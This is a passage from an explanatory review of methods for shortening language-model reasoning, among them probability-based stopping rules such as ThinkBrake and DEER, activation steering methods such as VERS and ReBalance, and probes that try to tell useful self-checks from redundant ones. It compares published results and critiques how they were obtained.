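Several stopping rules estimate the same thing without a probe. Dynasor-CoT extracts answers partway through the reasoning and stops when they are consistent. DEER stops when the model assigns a high probability to a trial answer.

ThinkBrake, from Song and colleagues, doesn't need a trial answer. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning with the probability of the most likely other token. It stops when

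log(probability of best other token / probability of end marker) ≤ τ

For the Qwen3 models, Song and colleagues set τ at 0.1. If the end marker has a probability of 30%, the reasoning stops as long as no other token has more than about 33%. They prove that, when the model always picks its most probable token, this rule is the same as adding a fixed bonus to the end marker's score at the end of each sentence. ThinkBrake is therefore a token penalty in reverse, since it raises the score of the end marker instead of lowering the score of "Wait".

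These are their results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Each cell shows accuracy and the change in reasoning tokens.

| Stopping rule | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 76.2% | 83.7% |
| Dynasor-CoT | 87.2%, −42.1% | 53.3%, −28.9% | 76.0%, −23.0% |
| DEER | 94.4%, −14.2% | 60.0%, −37.9% | 79.0%, −21.8% |
| ThinkBrake | 96.6%, −20.4% | 62.8%, −33.4% | 79.7%, −26.5% |

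All three rules lost at least 13 points on AIME 2025. ThinkBrake did much better on Qwen3-14B, where it saved 15.8% of tokens on average and accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.0%.

On MATH problems, ThinkBrake's savings are close to the probe's. ThinkBrake saved 23.2% with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and lost 1.8 points, while the probe saved 24% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and lost 0.4. The models and settings differ, so this doesn't show that the probe is better. Zhang and colleagues compared their probe only with the fixed-number rule, so it's unclear whether the probe detects anything that the probability of a trial answer would miss.

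In principle, the two kinds of signal differ little here. The probe uses the last-layer activation, and the model computes its next-token scores from that same activation. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has numbers, so the full list of scores normally contains everything in the activation except its overall size. A linear probe on the last layer could therefore be rebuilt as a weighted sum of token scores. ThinkBrake uses just two of those scores. The probe may well make better use of the list, but it would do so through training on an answer key, not through information missing from the output.

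Song and colleagues measured how much a perfect stopping rule could save by forcing Qwen3-4B-Thinking to answer at the end of every sentence, then picking the best stopping point in hindsight. Average accuracy rose by 8 points and reasoning tokens fell by 72%. No real rule could reach this upper limit, because a trace with hundreds of sentences gives the model hundreds of chances to hit the right answer by luck.

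An experiment by Vitenko shows why stopping at a settled answer is risky. He let Qwen3-1.7B reason on 387 questions until four trial answers in a row agreed, then continued from the same text in several ways. Compared with letting the model continue unsteered, returning the settled answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. Ending the reasoning there and letting the model write out its answer lowered it by 3.9 points. Continuing with VERS, his steering method, removed 75% of the remaining reasoning and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, with an uncertainty of about three points either way.

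This favours steering over stopping, because a steered model can still correct itself. But in Vitenko's comparison on 400 MATH problems, DEER, a stopping rule that uses only outputs, did at least as well as full-strength VERS, one of the newest activation-based methods. DEER saved 37.6% of tokens, after counting those spent on its trial answers, and lost 2.94 points, while VERS saved 32.2% and lost 3.12.

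### Confidence as a signal

ReBalance also gets its signal from the model's certainty, but it responds by steering activations. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, treat strongly varying confidence as a sign of overthinking and persistent overconfidence as a sign of underthinking. They average the activations that go with each pattern in a small set of examples and use the averages to compute a steering vector. During a run, the model's current confidence sets the vector's strength and direction, so the method can encourage more or less exploration.

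This doesn't require searching the trace for "Wait". But confidence normally means how much probability a model gives to the tokens it writes, and any program with access to those probabilities can track it. A text-only method could use the same signal to strengthen or weaken a token penalty, as CALM does with the number of rechecks. ReBalance could respond better to that signal if its vector does more than such a penalty.

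*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that uses the output's entropy to decide when to steer. The model writes several possible next steps at uncertain points, and a language model judges which of them make progress. The method is meant to find correct solutions in fewer attempts, not to shorten each trace. It too takes its signal from the output and from a reader of the text, then steers by changing the activations.

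### A region of efficient steps

Hou, Li and You (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, begin with a definition of waste that uses neither keywords nor activations. They call it *progress*, and it has two parts. One is how much a step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. The other is how many tokens it saves:

tokens saved = expected remaining length before the step − expected remaining length after it − length of the step

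Suppose that a model continuing from just before a step would write 1,000 more tokens on average. The step itself takes 100 tokens, and the model would then write 700 more on average, so the step saves 200 tokens. Hou and colleagues estimate these averages by having the model continue ten times from just before the step and ten times from just after it.

In one trace, a step that began "Wait, that seems a lot. Let me check" added 1,248 tokens by this measure, while a later step that began "Wait a second, just to make sure" saved 1,201. Estimates from ten continuations are noisy, so neither number is strong evidence alone. Still, this definition could be used to find waste that a reader would miss, including waste in ordinary calculations, using only the model's outputs. Its drawback is that it requires running the model 20 times for each step.

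Hou and colleagues therefore used a less demanding method. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 300 MATH questions with the correct answers and asked for compact derivations. They kept only the finished derivations and discarded the reasoning before them. For comparison, they collected the model's normal responses to the same questions. They fed both kinds of text back into the model and recorded the activations at blank lines.

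In a two-dimensional plot of these activations, the points from compact derivations formed a dense region, with the points from normal responses scattered around it. The method itself uses 10 to 16 dimensions and draws eight flat boundaries around the region, each placed to keep at least 90% of the compact steps inside. During a run, it checks the activation at every blank line and, if the activation is outside the region, moves it to the nearest point of the region. Unlike SEAL, it leaves steps alone when they already look efficient.

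These are the results on MATH-500, with accuracy and average tokens. The prompt asks the model to think concisely.

| Method | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.1%, 4,476 | 91.6%, 3,647 | 95.2%, 4,587 | 96.2%, 4,559 |
| Prompt | 82.0%, 3,832 | 91.8%, 3,225 | 95.4%, 3,834 | 96.5%, 3,623 |
| DEER | 72.2%, 2,578 | 89.6%, 2,245 | 94.8%, 3,947 | 94.4%, 3,262 |
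| SEAL | 82.4%, 3,460 | 90.6%, 2,838 | 94.6%, 4,015 | 95.4%, 3,788 |
| ReBalance | 83.0%, 3,697 | 92.1%, 3,384 | 95.2%, 4,137 | 95.4%, 4,222 |
| Efficient region | 83.2%, 2,949 | 92.2%, 2,599 | 95.8%, 3,550 | 96.8%, 3,510 |

The efficient-region method has the highest accuracy for every model. It also saves far more tokens than the prompt on the two DeepSeek models, but only slightly more on Qwen3-14B (23.0% versus 20.5%). The prompt saves more tokens than ReBalance on three of the four models.

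Hou and colleagues ran the other methods with their default settings but tested settings for their own method on MATH-500, so the table probably makes their method look somewhat better than it is. Their largest gain in accuracy, from 26.9% to 39.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, is also partly due to a limit of 16,384 tokens. Asking the model for concise reasoning produced more than half of that gain.

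This method got its signal from a change of prompt and an answer key, and no one sorted passages by their words. Yet it mostly removed what people had already found by reading. On MATH-500, reflection words fell from 28.5 per response to 6.0 for the smallest model and from 22.3 to 3.6 for the largest. When Hou and colleagues marked the steps that SEAL would classify as reflection or transition, most were outside the region.

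An output-based method could have found the contrast, because it is between two kinds of text that the same model wrote. Azizi and colleagues used a similar contrast between wordy traces and GPT-4o's concise solutions. The first contrast has the same weakness, since a finished derivation differs from a working trace in style as well as in efficiency. Hou and colleagues notice that compact derivations tend to open with "To" instead of "Okay", and in one example that first step alone saved about 2,500 tokens. Forcing every trace to open with "To" would be a simple text-only alternative.

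The activations do provide a measure of how far the current step is from the compact ones. For normal responses, the average distance from the region of compact steps correlated with length at 0.50, and wrong answers tended to be farther away. A reader might be able to rate steps the same way, but would have to do so at every blank line while the model writes. Hou and colleagues' calculation takes less than a millisecond each time.

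### Turning activations into text

The step-level autoencoder of March 2026 learns mostly from text, though it may look like a purer attempt to find structure in activations. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) feed a small language model a reasoning step and everything before it. The network compresses the step into a list of features, few of them active, and a second language model has to reconstruct the step from those features and the earlier text. Since the second model also receives the earlier text, the features need to hold only what the step adds.

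On grade-school problems, probes on these features were 78.6% accurate at predicting whether a step was correct, compared with 70.5% for a naive baseline. On MATH-500, they were 82.7% accurate, compared with 86.9% for an ordinary token-level autoencoder. The probes were much better than the ordinary autoencoder at predicting a step's length and first word.

Yang and colleagues take the results on correctness to suggest that models have some information about whether a step is right before they write it. Their set-up can't show this, because the network reads the whole step before producing the features, so it found the signal by reading the text. The network was also trained to reproduce that text, so its success on length and first words is unsurprising. The steps came from existing collections of solutions and the network was a separately trained model, so the features describe the text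 rather than the state of the model that wrote it. Yang and colleagues don't use the features to shorten traces, but to give more weight to answers whose steps look correct when combining several attempts.

VERS instead turns a reasoning model's own activations into words. It uses a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The first generates a description of an activation, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Vitenko trained such a pair on activations from layer 20 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B.

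To build his steering direction, he took one correct solution to a competition problem and found 35 blank lines where the next paragraph began with a doubt marker such as "Wait" or "But". The first network described the activation at each of them. The last paragraph of a description usually predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed sentence saying that the model would probably carry on, with words such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows". The second network converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and he averaged the differences:

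N = average of (rebuilt from edited description − rebuilt from original description)

with each difference, and then the average, rescaled to length one.

This method still depended on reading the text, both to find the 35 places by keyword and to write the replacement by hand. Vitenko says he didn't test whether the descriptions were necessary. The second network might produce a similar direction from two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing. The descriptions are also unreliable. On reasoning traces, the two networks captured only 30% of the variation in the activations, compared with 63% on web and chat text, and one description quoted a sentence that wasn't in the trace.

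They did suggest a pattern, however. Vitenko compared descriptions from similar depths in 289 traces. The word "answer" appeared in about 60% of those written just before a doubt paragraph and in 22.5% of those written before an ordinary one. He infers that the model tends to start doubting once it has an answer, whether or not the answer is right. A reader could also have noticed this in the text. In the pens trace, the first "Wait" comes directly after £8. In 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues had counted the solutions that follow a first correct answer.

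One result is harder to explain as a rediscovery of "Wait". Vitenko tested the VERS direction and his difference-in-means direction on 150 mostly grade-school questions, adding each at the same strength at every paragraph break. Each removed about 90% of the doubt paragraphs, but VERS shortened the median trace by 55%, while the difference-in-means direction shortened it by only 27%. So VERS must also have removed text that his list of doubt markers doesn't cover. It is unclear what that text was and whether a prompt would also have removed it.

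Training on traces written under VERS also shortened a model's reasoning far more than training on its own short traces did, so the steered traces contained something the normal ones lacked. Vitenko trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on its shortest correct normal traces and another on its shortest correct steered traces, then tested both without steering on 1,000 new MATH problems. The first copy wrote 0.2% fewer tokens, and the second wrote 33.2% fewer but lost 0.85 points of accuracy. None of the four trained copies he compares was trained on traces shortened by asking the model to be brief, which would have been the closest text-only equivalent.

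### Can activations show which checks are needed?

The most valuable discovery would be a way to tell useful checks from redundant ones, because both can begin with the same words. Vitenko looked for one in 1,000 traces. He called a stretch of doubt *productive* if the model's trial answer was wrong before it and right after it, and *redundant* if the answer was right both times. He found that 1.8% of these stretches were productive and 41% were redundant. In most of the others, the answer stayed wrong.

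A probe on the activation just before a paragraph expressing doubt distinguished productive from redundant stretches with an AUC of 0.75. A second probe, applied at every paragraph break, predicted whether a productive stretch was about to begin with an AUC of 0.84. Part of the second probe's higher score may come from the easier task of predicting that the model is about to express any doubt.

He then tried to use this information in two ways. First, he built a steering direction from redundant stretches alone, hoping it would leave useful checks in place, but it was almost identical to a direction built from productive stretches (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). Second, he used the probe to switch VERS off whenever it predicted a useful check. This saved 20.1% of tokens on 400 hard MATH problems. Switching VERS off equally often at random saved 29.5%, with accuracy that was, if anything,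 slightly higher.

Useful checks are rare, which helps explain the failure. When so few stretches of doubt correct an answer, even a fairly good probe will mostly raise false alarms, and each false alarm restores a redundant check. The probe was also trained on unsteered traces, but steering changes the activations it reads.

Activations may therefore hold information about which checks matter, but nobody has yet used it to improve the trade-off between length and accuracy. It is also unclear whether the text lacks this information. Vitenko's labels came from trial answers, and a reader can see a change like the one in his geometry example, from 624 to the 288 given in the problem. To test whether a reader could match the probe's 0.84, researchers could give a language model the same trace up to the same paragraph break and ask whether a useful check is about to begin.
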